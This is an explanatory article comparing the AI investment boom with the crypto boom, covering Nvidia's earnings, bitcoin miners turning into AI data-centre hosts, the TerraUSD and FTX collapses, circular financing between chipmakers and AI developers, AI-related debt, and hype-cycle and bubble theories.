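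AI made Nvidia a much larger company. In the quarter before ChatGPT's release, it had revenue of $5.9 billion and net income of $680 million. Wang and Chen put its revenue at $81.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2026, the first of its 2027 financial year, with $75.2 billion of that from data centres. Two quarters later, according to results that Xinhua reported in November 2026, revenue was $115.8 billion and net income was $65.3 billion. Revenue was about 20 times what it had been four years earlier, and that quarter's profit was larger than the roughly $56 billion of revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic together earned in the first nine months of 2026.

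Nvidia keeps about 56 cents of each dollar of sales as profit because demand for its best chips has outrun supply and few companies can make anything comparable. Wang and Chen therefore argue that real earnings support chipmakers' values much more than those of many start-ups that build AI products. But chipmakers' earnings depend on customers continuing to spend, as Nvidia learned in 2018. Some of those customers still rely on investors' money, and Nvidia itself has invested in several of them. The Information has more recently reported on unsold servers and falling rental prices for Nvidia's chips. These would probably be the first signs of a downturn, but a few months of slack don't prove that demand has peaked.

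### From mining ether to hosting AI

Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, nearly eleven weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Owners of ether now lock up their coins for the right to add new blocks, which uses over 99% less electricity than mining. Miners suddenly had to find another use for millions of graphics cards.

Few of those cards were suitable for large AI models. Mining ether needed about 5 gigabytes of memory, and each card could work alone. A model the size of GPT-3 needs about 350 gigabytes just to hold its internal numbers, so it would have to be spread over at least 35 typical mining cards. Those cards lack the fast connections needed to work together efficiently. Bitcoin mining machines were even less useful, since their chips can do only the calculation that bitcoin requires. Many ether miners sold their cards to gamers or switched to smaller cryptocurrencies.

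CoreWeave was better placed than most crypto miners to move into AI. Three former commodity traders founded it in 2017 to mine ether, and in 2019 it began renting GPUs to other businesses. When Ethereum ended mining, CoreWeave stopped mining and bought large numbers of Nvidia's data-centre chips, mostly with borrowed money. Its revenue rose from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024 and just over $5 billion in 2025. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with OpenAI and $14.2 billion with Meta. It still made a net loss of $863 million in 2024, partly because of interest on its debts.

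Bitcoin miners had land with large electricity connections, which was more valuable to AI companies than the mining machines. A new data centre may wait years for such a connection. The miners' sites were often in places with cheap power, and miners could take out their machines and rebuild the sites for AI tenants.

| Former or current miner | AI customer | Contract | Average a year |
|---|---|---|---|
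| Core Scientific | CoreWeave | about $10.2bn over 12 years | $0.85bn |
| TeraWulf | Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, with Google guaranteeing some payments | $6.7bn over 10 years | $0.67bn |
| IREN | Microsoft | $9.7bn over 5 years | $1.94bn |
| Cipher Mining | Amazon | $5.5bn over 15 years | $0.37bn |
| Hut 8 | Fluidstack, for Anthropic | $7bn over 15 years | $0.47bn |

The companies announced these contracts in 2024 and 2025. IREN's contract brings in the most each year because IREN supplies the chips, which it agreed to buy for $5.8 billion, as well as the building. The others mainly provide space, power and cooling. The totals are revenue spread over many years, and the companies must first pay for construction out of that revenue.

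Hut 8's contract covers 245 megawatts and brings in about $1.9 million a year per megawatt. At the bitcoin price of 5 December 2026, a miner of average efficiency would earn about $430,000 a year per megawatt and would have to pay for electricity out of that, whereas AI tenants usually pay for their own. The AI building costs far more, but its rent doesn't fall with the price of bitcoin.

Core Scientific shows how much this changed a mining company's prospects. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2022 and came out of it in January 2024. That June it rejected an offer of about $1 billion from CoreWeave. In July 2025 CoreWeave agreed to buy it for about $9 billion in CoreWeave shares, but Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down because many thought the company was worth more. In this case AI rescued part of the crypto industry, and the main winners were investors who had kept or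 bought the shares after the bankruptcy.

### What people gain or lose without investing

Free AI tools may be worth a lot to people who bring AI companies no revenue. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson had people make a series of choices between money and access to generative AI, to estimate how much Americans would need to be paid to give it up for a month. The average was $98. Across about 82 million regular users, that comes to $97 billion a year, far more than AI companies were earning from American customers at the time.

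The estimate is uncertain, because people usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a user who lost one chatbot could switch to another. But even a quarter of the figure would be a large benefit. OpenAI's investors are paying part of the cost of providing it. If they want their money back, OpenAI may eventually raise prices, tighten limits or show more ads, which it has already begun to test.

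Crypto users who never speculated got cheaper transfers and easier access to dollars. Their gains are harder to measure, and I know of no comparable estimate.

Other people lost money without investing in either boom. Customers who left their savings on FTX had often thought they were safe there. The homework-help company Chegg said in May 2023 that ChatGPT was reducing its number of new subscribers. Its shares fell by almost half in a day, and in October 2025 it cut 45% of its staff. Authors complained that AI companies had used their books without permission, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies.

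| Group | Crypto | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and early backers | Gained if they sold to later buyers before prices fell | Large gains, still mostly on paper |
| Retail investors | Most who bought near the 2021 peak lost unless they sold during the 2024–25 rise | Nvidia's early buyers gained; many buyers of small fashionable shares lost |
| Main operating companies | Coinbase made $3.6bn in 2021 and lost $2.6bn in 2022 | Anthropic is close to breaking even; OpenAI is losing more than $10bn a quarter |
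| Companies holding customers' dollars | Tether gained, with $4.5bn of operating profit in nine months of 2026 | No close equivalent |
| Chip suppliers | Nvidia and mining-machine makers gained, then suffered when demand fell | Nvidia gained most, with $65.3bn of profit in one quarter |
| Owners of sites and power | Many miners failed or nearly failed in 2022 | Surviving miners won contracts worth billions |
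| People harmed without investing | Customers of failed exchanges | Firms such as Chegg that compete with free chatbots; authors whose work AI companies used without permission |
| Users who pay little or nothing | Cheap transfers and access to dollars, but no interest and some risk that the issuer fails | Free tools worth perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year in the US alone |

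## Were both booms financed in circles, and who is hurt if one fails?

Both booms relied partly on circular financing, in which a company funds demand for its own product or token. Crypto's arrangements were much weaker than AI's. TerraUSD and FTX's token had little value beyond people's confidence in the companies behind them, and both lost most of their value within days. Chip and cloud companies fund some of their own AI sales, but the chips are real and outside customers use them. An AI crash could still hurt far more people than the crypto crash did, because AI companies have borrowed heavily, make up a large part of ordinary savers' share funds and are paying for a construction boom.

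### How TerraUSD and Luna fell together

Terraform Labs, run by the South Korean developer Do Kwon, issued TerraUSD and a related token called Luna. Anyone could swap one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna, or a dollar's worth of Luna for one new TerraUSD. If TerraUSD slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy it, swap it for $1 of Luna, sell the Luna and keep 2 cents. These purchases pushed the price back towards a dollar.

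The system worked only while people wanted to buy Luna. Suppose there are 1,000 TerraUSD and 100 Luna worth $20 each. Holders redeem 200 TerraUSD at a time and sell the Luna they receive, so Luna's price falls between rounds.

| Round | Luna price | Luna in existence | Value of all Luna | TerraUSD outstanding | New Luna needed to redeem 200 TerraUSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 100 | $2,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
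| 2 | $8 | 110 | $880 | 800 | 25 |
| 3 | $2 | 135 | $270 | 600 | 100 |
| 4 | $0.25 | 235 | $59 | 400 | 800 |

After four rounds there are 1,035 Luna, more than ten times as many as at the start. By the third round all the Luna is worth less than the remaining TerraUSD, so the last TerraUSD holders cannot get their dollars back. Holders who see this coming have a strong reason to get out first, as in a bank run.

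In the real collapse, Luna fell from about $80 in early May 2022 to a fraction of a cent a week later, while the number of Luna tokens rose from about 350 million to 6.5 trillion. A foundation that Kwon had set up to defend TerraUSD spent almost all of its roughly 80,000 bitcoin, worth well over $2 billion, but could not stop the collapse.

Most people held TerraUSD for the interest. Anchor, a lending service that Terraform had built, paid depositors almost 20% a year, and just before the crash it held about $14 billion, roughly three quarters of all TerraUSD. That interest cost around $2.7 billion a year. Anchor's borrowers paid much less, so the foundation subsidised depositors by adding about $450 million to Anchor's reserves in February 2022. New depositors also helped to push up Luna's price, since creating TerraUSD meant destroying Luna, and a higher Luna price made TerraUSD look safer.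 When depositors left in May, this process reversed, pushing Luna's price down and making TerraUSD look less safe.

TerraUSD had already fallen below a dollar in May 2021, a year before it collapsed. When it recovered, Kwon said the swap system had restored the price, but in fact a trading firm had secretly bought large amounts of TerraUSD. Kwon pleaded guilty to fraud in August 2025, and a US judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that December.

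### How Alameda borrowed against FTX's own token

FTX created a token called FTT in 2019. It gave holders discounts on trading fees, and FTX spent a third of its fee income buying the tokens back. FTT therefore had a real source of value, but only while FTX stayed in business.

FTX's sister firm, Alameda, held a huge amount of FTT, FTX's own token, and used it as security for loans. Suppose an exchange creates 100 tokens for nothing, gives 80 to a sister firm and sells 20 to the public, and the price settles at $25. The sister firm now has $2,000 on paper and may be able to borrow $1,000 in real money. But the public's tokens are worth only $500. If the sister firm fails to repay, the lender has to sell the pledged tokens in a tiny market, probably just as people are losing faith in the exchange.

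Alameda was in much the same position. On 2 November 2022 CoinDesk reported that the firm had listed $14.6 billion of assets and $8 billion of debts at the end of June. About $5.8 billion of the assets were FTT, more than all the FTT then in public circulation. Without FTT, Alameda's assets barely covered its debts, and many of those remaining assets were tokens that were also hard to sell.

Four days later Binance, FTX's largest rival, said it would sell its FTT, worth more than $500 million. Alameda publicly offered to buy the tokens at $22 each. On 8 November the price fell far below $22, and FTX stopped paying out withdrawals. Cornelli and colleagues found that bitcoin, ether and other tokens fell by more than 20% in a few days.

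The fall in FTT's price started the panic, but FTX was short of money because Alameda had taken roughly $8 billion of customers' deposits. An exchange that had kept those deposits could have survived the loss of its own token.

### What happens when a supplier funds its customer

In AI, the supplier is usually a chipmaker or a cloud company, and the customer is a model developer. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $3 billion to make.

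| Effect on the chipmaker | Sale to a customer with its own money | Sale to a customer it has funded |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10bn | $10bn |
| Profit on the sale | $7bn | $7bn |
| Change in cash | +$7bn | −$3bn |
| Shares in the customer | none | $10bn |
| Overall result if the customer later fails | $7bn gain | $3bn loss |

Revenue and profit are the same in both columns, but in the second the chipmaker has really exchanged chips for shares. The shares may be a good investment, but if they aren't, the chipmaker is $10 billion worse off than if it had sold the chips to someone else.

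Most AI deals also involve money from outside investors and lenders. If the developer raises $30 billion from them on top of the chipmaker's $10 billion and spends it all on chips, the chipmaker pays $12 billion to make the chips and ends up with $18 billion more cash than it had before investing. Three quarters of its revenue now comes from outsiders. If the developer fails, the chipmaker keeps the $18 billion and the outsiders lose most of their $30 billion.

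A supplier can also help a customer by guaranteeing its rent or loan. The guarantee lets a weak borrower raise money as if it were a strong one. The supplier pays nothing unless the customer stops paying, but then it may have to pay a great deal.

### The largest AI deals

The best-known example is Nvidia's arrangement with OpenAI. *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025) quotes the original terms, under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion and OpenAI would fill data centres with millions of Nvidia chips. This was only a letter of intent, and by February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling the figure "never a commitment", according to *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (The News International, 2026). Nvidia instead invested $30 billion in OpenAI's shares.

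Headline figures for AI deals are often poor evidence of how much money will move. In July 2026 the press reported that Nvidia would guarantee $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data centre, and other reports that month put Nvidia's total financing for OpenAI at $600 billion. The guarantee Nvidia signed in August was for $105 billion, according to *Is there an AI bubble?*, an online map of AI deals by Francis, a marketing educator.

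Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have similar arrangements with Anthropic, investing in it and selling it computing power. According to *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia* (Baker, 2026), Amazon invested $8 billion in 2023 and 2024 and $5 billion more in 2026, while Alphabet added $10 billion in 2026.

| Supplier and customer | What the supplier provides | What the customer agreed to buy | Position in late 2026 |
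|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI | $30bn investment and a $105bn guarantee | Nvidia chips, mostly through data centres that others own | Guarantee signed in August; the $100bn plan lapsed |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $13bn invested since 2023 | More than $100bn of computing over ten years | Amazon has committed to buying more shares |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | $10bn in 2026, on top of earlier investments | At least $121.3bn of Google computing | Alphabet has committed to buying more shares |
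| Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic | Up to $15bn, announced in November 2025 | $30bn of Microsoft computing | Both also bought shares alongside the November listing |

The chipmaker AMD's October 2025 deal with OpenAI looks more like crypto. It gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. So AMD is paying its customer with shares that become more valuable when investors like the deal. AMD's share price rose by almost a quarter on the day the deal was announced. But AMD sells tens of billions of dollars of chips a year to other customers, while FTX had no comparable business to support FTT once its deposits were missing.

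### Borrowing against chips and contracts

Cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda borrow against their GPUs, as materialtech's *data centers the canary in the ai hype coalmine* describes. CoreWeave raised $7.5 billion this way in 2024. The lender can seize the chips if the borrower stops paying, so it needs to know what used chips will be worth. That is hard to predict because newer chips can make old ones much less valuable.

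Some chipmakers therefore guarantee lenders a minimum value for the chips. Suppose a cloud company buys chips for $1 billion and borrows $700 million against them. It fails two years later, still owing $450 million, and the chips sell for only $300 million. The lender loses $150 million unless a chipmaker's guarantee covers it. The chipmaker would then have to pay just as weak demand for chips was reducing its own sales. Yicai, summarising a report by the US Federal Reserve, wrote that chipmakers and big cloud companies often take shares in the borrowers whose debts they support. Their exposure to a downturn may therefore be much larger than their published debts suggest.

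Cloud companies can also use contracts as security for loans. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from the cloud company Oracle over roughly five years. A cloud company can show lenders a contract like that, borrow to build the data centre and spend much of the loan on Nvidia's chips. Oracle, its lenders, its builders and Nvidia then all depend on one customer that is still losing money. Lenders have noticed this risk, and Francis reports that Oracle recently paid up to 8.65% a year to borrow $10 billion, a high rate for a large established company.

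### Does the money really go round in a circle?

Huang's defence was that Nvidia puts in "a little bit of money" and "a lot of money comes back". At the end of July 2026 Nvidia's shares in its customers were worth $99 billion, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. Even if customers had received the whole increase in cash and spent it on Nvidia's chips, it would explain less than a third of the company's revenue of about $300 billion that year. The true share is smaller because some of the increase must come from rising share prices. Most of the money therefore came from elsewhere, but $99 billion is still a large sum, and it doesn't include the $105 billion guarantee.

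Baker, an economist and a critic of these deals, thinks Nvidia has supported its customers so heavily that demand for its chips will drop sharply if its next chief executive is less willing to do so. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, so investors may soon find out whether Baker is right. Baker accepts that there is nothing wrong with investing in a promising start-up that is also a customer. He objects that much of the money Anthropic pays Amazon and Alphabet came either from those two companies or from investors persuaded by their support.

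Baker's argument was more persuasive in 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic had few customers, than it is now that customers pay for its everyday computing. It fits OpenAI better, since OpenAI still relies on investors to cover more than half of its costs. It may also fit Anthropic again in a few years, when much larger computing bills come due.

The suppliers' investments also make it difficult to tell how much AI the public would buy without them. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". This criticism is fair even if every chip is in use, because a developer with subsidised computing can sell its product cheaply, and the customers it attracts may leave when the price rises.

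### What AI's circles share with FTT

FTT is an extreme case of what bankers call wrong-way risk, where a lender's collateral loses value for the same reason the borrower fails. Alameda's lenders held a token that could keep its value only if FTX survived. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world's financial system, applied the term to AI in October 2026. In a passage quoted by Francis, it warned that when suppliers own shares in their customers or lend to them, those shares and loans lose value just when the suppliers' expected revenue from those customers is in danger.

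More would be left after a failure in AI than in crypto. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose its investment and have to pay some of OpenAI's rent, but other companies could use the chips and buildings, probably at lower prices. Nvidia made a profit of more than $65 billion in its latest quarter, so about five months' profit at that rate would cover the whole guarantee. Its profits would also fall if AI demand collapsed, but Nvidia has far greater resources than Alameda had.

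Older technology companies are a closer match. Francis points to Lucent, Nortel and Motorola, which lent telephone companies money to buy their equipment during the internet boom, counted the purchases as revenue and later wrote off the loans. Many of the customers went bankrupt even though the equipment was real and the internet kept growing.

AI suppliers are also more open than FTX was, because they have to publish audited accounts and don't secretly use customers' deposits to fund their deals. Those accounts may still leave out a large part of the risk.

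### Why the 2022 crash stayed mostly inside crypto

TerraUSD's collapse spread through crypto. The hedge fund Three Arrows Capital lost heavily on Luna and defaulted on more than $650 million it owed to Voyager, which paid customers interest on their crypto. Voyager and a similar company, Celsius, froze withdrawals and went bankrupt. BlockFi, which had lent to Alameda, filed for bankruptcy 17 days after FTX did.

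Few of these losses reached the rest of the economy. Cornelli and colleagues tested whether, in the week after each crash, share prices and borrowing conditions worsened more in countries where crypto apps were more widely used, and found a weak link at best. They warned that the damage could have been much larger if crypto had had closer ties to ordinary finance.

A week is a short time, and a delayed effect appeared just after their bulletin came out. In March 2023 two US banks with many crypto customers closed within days of each other. One was Silvergate, which had to sell bonds at a loss when crypto companies withdrew most of their deposits after FTX failed. The other, Signature Bank, was larger and closed amid a wider run that began with Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology start-ups. Rising interest rates had already cut the value of many banks' bonds, so crypto was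 only part of the cause. Depositors got all their money back.

### AI's debts are much larger

Crypto buyers mostly lost money they had chosen to invest, while AI companies owe money to bondholders, insurers and banks, which all have obligations of their own.

Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount. That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. If chipmakers and data-centre operators were included, AI borrowing would exceed the British government's.

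The Federal Reserve's figures are larger because it counts more kinds of borrower. According to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt made up about 31% of the year's borrowing by highly rated companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023.

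Bonds are only part of what the companies may have to pay. The Fed found that seven large technology companies had also signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started, and had more than $2 trillion of guarantees and of contracts they must pay for whether or not they use the service. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the Bank's total for the largest cloud companies is similar, at slightly more than $4 trillion including ordinary debt. These totals are the most the companies could have to pay, often over many years, not the amount they have borrowed, and some of the guarantees will never cost them anything.

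Meta's data centre in Louisiana shows how a company can keep such a commitment off its balance sheet. In October 2025 Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl set up a separate company to build it, and that company borrowed about $27 billion. The funds own 80% of the company, and Meta rents the building. Meta can leave after a few years, but it promised to pay investors, up to a limit, if the building is then worth less than an agreed amount. Investors lent on good terms because of this promise, but the debt belongs to the separate company.

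If a tenant with less money than Meta stopped paying rent, the owners of the building would lose first, followed by lenders who accepted more risk in return for higher interest. The Fed says high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold much of this riskier debt, so some of the losses would fall on people saving for retirement. The largest US banks have almost $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private lenders and power companies, but that includes many sound loans that have little to do with AI.

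Fed governor Michael Barr warned that when nobody knows who holds the risk, frightened investors may sell everything. In a Fed survey of 23 market professionals, 87% named AI an important threat to the financial system, up from 50% in May. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this makes stress more likely to spread from one area to another.

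There are good reasons not to expect a crisis like 2008. The big cloud companies earn a lot from older businesses, US banks have near-record capital to absorb losses, and the IMF said in April 2026 that the effect of circular financing on financial stability "appears modest currently". But borrowing has grown quickly since then, and more is expected. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt.

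### Savers and builders would feel an AI crash

AI companies also make up a large part of ordinary people's savings, whereas crypto never made up a comparable share of pension funds. The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025) reported that a few companies dominated US share indexes even more than in the internet boom. By late 2025 the ten largest companies made up about 40% of the S&P 500, and most of them sold AI chips or spent heavily on AI. If companies that make up a third of an index fund lost half their value, a saver with $60,000 in the fund would lose $10,000 even if the other shares held steady.

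A fall in share prices alone may not do much wider damage, though. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week in November 2026, more than twice what the whole crypto market lost in the 2022 collapse. The Bank of England found that the fall had limited effects on other markets, and prices then partly recovered. A longer fall could do more harm, especially if investors who had borrowed to buy AI shares had to sell government bonds to repay their loans.

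If the AI boom failed, it would hurt people who own no shares most directly through cuts in construction. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI-related capital expenditure would reach about $765 billion in 2026, according to Wang and Chen. That equals about 2.4% of US national income, though some of the building is in other countries. If companies halved this spending, they would cancel about $380 billion of orders a year, enough to turn slow US growth into a recession if the whole loss fell there. The effect on the US would be smaller because many of the chips come from Asia, so Taiwan and South Korea would lose much of the work. Electricians, building firms and towns that had planned around new data centres would also lose work. Bitcoin miners bought machines and electricity too, but on a far smaller scale.

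Even without a crash, the AI boom may already be costing some people outside the industry money. The Bank of England thinks AI companies' demand for money may be helping to push up interest rates around the world, which makes mortgages and government debt more expensive.

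## Do theories of hype and bubbles fit both booms?

Economists' theories of bubbles fit both booms fairly well, but the best-known theory of hype fits neither. Crypto has boomed and crashed three times since 2017 without settling into widespread everyday use, while AI's users and revenue kept growing even as analysts said enthusiasm for it had collapsed. Bubble theory separates the part of a price based on the cash an asset is expected to generate from the part based on hopes of selling it to someone else. Hopes of resale may account for almost all of bitcoin's price, while their importance in AI seems to vary a lot between kinds of company.

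### Gartner's hype cycle

In 1995 the US technology advisory firm Gartner introduced the hype cycle, a curve that shows how expectations of a new technology change over time. Excitement rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", then falls into a "trough of disillusionment". Technologies that survive climb the "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where they are in mainstream use. The lesson for managers is not to rush in at the peak or give up in the trough.

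Gartner's analysts place dozens of technologies on the curve every August. Bushell-Embling's *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype* (2016) reported that they had put machine learning, the branch of AI behind today's models, at the peak, with blockchain rapidly approaching it. Gartner added generative AI to the chart in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. By August 2024 it was past the peak and heading for the trough, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). A year later Gartner had put AI in the trough, according to an article in The Atlantic excerpted by Inside View (2025).

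Gartner's 2016 chart placed machine learning at the peak of its hype, six years before the largest boom in the field's history. Gartner listed generative AI separately, which avoids an open contradiction, but an investor who took the chart literally would have expected the excitement to fade.

### How often technologies follow the curve

Few technologies follow the whole of Gartner's hype cycle, from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. In 2024 The Economist, building on work by the investor Michael Mullany, traced technologies through decades of Gartner's charts and found that perhaps a fifth did. Many others became common without a crash. Of those that fell into disappointment, six in ten never recovered.

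That last figure matters most for anyone holding an asset that has just collapsed. If most technologies in the trough stay there, being in it is a mildly bad sign, even though people often cite the hype cycle as a reason for patience because its chart shows a recovery coming next.

Academic reviewers have also criticized the hype cycle. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the pattern in Gartner's data and found inconsistencies in its reports. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that other scholars have called the cycle a folk theory, an idea that people in an industry share and act on without much evidence.

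One problem is that the curve is hard to prove wrong, because expectations have no unit of measurement and Gartner's analysts decide where each technology sits. They can also rename a technology, split it in two or drop it from the chart.

### Crypto has peaked three times since 2017

| Bitcoin's peak | Price at the peak | Lowest price afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | just under $20,000 | about $3,200 (December 2018) | 84% |
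| November 2021 | about $69,000 | about $15,500 (November 2022) | 78% |
| October 2025 | about $126,000 | about $41,400 (5 December 2026, so far) | 67% |

The hype cycle has one peak, but bitcoin's price has had at least three, each higher than the last. The peaks were almost exactly four years apart, and each came 17 or 18 months after the supply of new coins was halved. Many traders therefore believe in a four-year cycle that has more to do with supply than with hype. Three cases are too few to establish that, and this shared belief can move prices by itself.

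The hype cycle could fit crypto's repeated booms if each was about something new. Start-ups' token sales drove the excitement in 2017, lending services and NFTs in 2021, and exchange-traded funds in 2025. On this reading, stablecoins may be close to the plateau of productivity, while NFTs are still in the trough. The reading is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any price history looks like a series of hype cycles if each peak counts as a new technology.

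Belsunces Gonçalves offers a better explanation of the repeated peaks. He argues that hype can revive after a disappointment, especially when a technology's uses are vague, because its promoters can attach it to a new promise. A drug such as insulin has one use, and if it fails, nobody can relaunch it as something else. His paper is about AI, but the argument also fits bitcoin very well. Promoters have presented bitcoin as a means of payment, digital gold, protection against inflation and an ordinary part of a pension portfolio.

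### AI's trough without a fall in use

The Atlantic article gave good reasons for disappointment with AI in 2025. Researchers at MIT tracked 300 publicly disclosed AI projects and found that 95% did not increase profits. In a survey by McKinsey, 71% of companies said they used generative AI, and more than 80% reported no tangible effect on their earnings.

Yet businesses roughly tripled their spending on generative AI that year, and OpenAI's valuation more than tripled in the 12 months to October 2025. Gartner's "trough" described the mood of managers who had tried the technology, not that of investors or users. Anyone who sold AI shares because of it would have missed a large rise.

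The economist Erik Brynjolfsson proposes the "productivity J-curve" to explain why spending can rise while profits do not. A business that adopts a new technology first pays to train staff and reorganise its work, so its measured productivity falls, and the gains arrive later. The usual example is factories that installed electricity. Many first replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old layout. The large gains came decades later, when factories put a motor on each machine and rearranged the work around those motors.

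The J-curve can also become an excuse, since a technology that will never pay off looks the same in its first years as one that will. The change since 2025 is that Anthropic's established customers have increased their spending about ninefold in a year. Gartner reports in its latest AI chart that customers now worry more about whether applications are reliable and worth the money than about what the models can do.

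Investors' own doubts came later, in the autumn of 2026, when AI shares fell sharply even though revenue was still growing. If that fall turns out to be AI's real trough, it will have come two years after Gartner predicted it.

### Splitting a price into two parts

Economists write the price of an asset as

P = F + B

where P is the price, F is the fundamental value and B is the bubble. F is what the asset is worth from the cash it is expected to pay its owner, with later payments counting for less. B is whatever remains. People pay it only because they expect to sell for more. Itay Goldstein, a finance professor quoted by Penn Today, describes how one motive replaces the other. Investors begin by asking what an asset is worth, and as the price rises they start asking how much higher it can go.

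A bubble can exist even if every investor is rational. Suppose a share costs $100, of which $40 is bubble, and investors want a return of 10% a year. They will accept the bubble if they expect it to be worth $44 next year. If there is a 20% chance that it bursts during the year and becomes worth nothing, it must reach $55 if it survives, a rise of 37.5%, because 80% of $55 is $44. So the more likely a crash becomes, the faster the price must rise to keep investors buying, and a rapid rise can be a sign that they know the danger.

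Sceptics can't always correct a price by betting against it. In the newsletter econjared, the economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings cite a 1990 paper by Brad De Long and others. The paper showed that enthusiastic traders can push a price even further from its true value, which may ruin a sceptic who is right but early.

Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, business professors at the University of Maryland, use a simpler definition. They told Maryland Today that bubbles are "episodes in which investors drive up prices and get fooled". Their definition doesn't require calculating F, but it means nobody can be sure of a bubble until it is over.

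### What is a bitcoin worth?

Bitcoin pays no interest, dividends or rent. If an asset's fundamental value is the value of its future cash payments, bitcoin's fundamental value is zero and its whole price is a bubble, whether it costs $126,000 or $41,400.

Bitcoin's defenders reply that this definition is wrong for money. A $20 note pays no income either, and people want it because they can buy things with it. That argument gives bitcoin some fundamental value, which can be roughly estimated. Suppose people made $100 billion of ordinary payments a year in bitcoin and each coin was spent five times a year. They would need to hold $20 billion of bitcoin. There are about 20 million coins, so each would be worth about $1,000.

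If people kept their coins as savings and spent each one only once in ten years, the same payments would require $1 trillion of bitcoin, or $50,000 a coin, which is above the price on 5 December 2026. But savers hold a coin for ten years only if they trust that others will want it afterwards, so calculating the higher figure means assuming the future demand that is in dispute.

This disagreement is about definitions, so more data won't settle it. Calling bitcoin a bubble in this sense also doesn't imply that it will end. The French economist Jean Tirole showed in 1985 that a bubble can in theory last indefinitely if the economy grows fast enough. Still, nothing limits how far bitcoin's price can fall if buyers lose interest, whereas a profitable company's shares become worth buying for its profits alone if they fall far enough.

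### What is an AI company worth?

AI companies have customers, so they can have a fundamental value, but estimates of it vary enormously. Anthropic was worth about $1.7 trillion at its listing in November 2026, counting shares still owed to staff. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year and the company pays them nothing for nine years. To justify the price, it would have to earn about $400 billion in the tenth year and every year after that. That is roughly one and a half times Nvidia's current annual profit. If profits instead grew by a modest 3% a year after the tenth year, $280 billion in that year would be enough.

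Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, gave another reason for caution about calling a bubble in a conversation published in Krugman (2026), *bubbel trubbel*. He argued that even a small chance of Anthropic coming to dominate the economy could justify its price. Furman had called Tesla a bubble in April 2017, when it was worth more than Ford or General Motors and made fewer than 100,000 cars a year. Its shares have since risen by about 2,000%. But he also noted that customers can switch AI models very easily, so profits may not last.

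Paul Krugman, a Nobel prize-winning economist, thinks the last point is decisive. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, from late November 2026, he accepts that AI may speed up growth and shift income from workers to owners. But he argues that high share prices make sense only if today's leading companies capture the profits, and that cheap Chinese models make this doubtful. He compares the big cloud companies with WorldCom, a telecoms company that went bankrupt after the internet boom.

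Krugman prefers to look at the total value of US shares divided by national income, which requires no forecast of AI's revenue. On 30 September 2026 this ratio was well above its level at the peak of the internet boom, and AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500. The measure is crude because US companies earn a good part of their profits abroad. Krugman says he is less confident that AI is a bubble than he was about US housing.

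AI share prices depend heavily on guesses about the future, as two days in December showed. On 1 December the Nasdaq-100 rose 1.7%, helped by a press report on OpenAI's ambitious plans for revenue and investment, according to trend's *US-Börsen* (2026). On 4 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the quarter. Nvidia fell 8.1% and CoreWeave 12% that day, while shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within hours. Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is under scrutiny because some of the company's advanced chips ended up in China.

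### Four conditions for a bubble

In their 2019 book, *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch compared 58 technologies to find out why some cause bubbles and others don't. Aeroplanes, transistors and broadcast radio caused bubbles, while lasers and FM radio did not. Four conditions made a bubble more likely: uncertainty about how the technology would make money, companies devoted to it alone ("pure plays"), inexperienced investors, and a persuasive story about the future.

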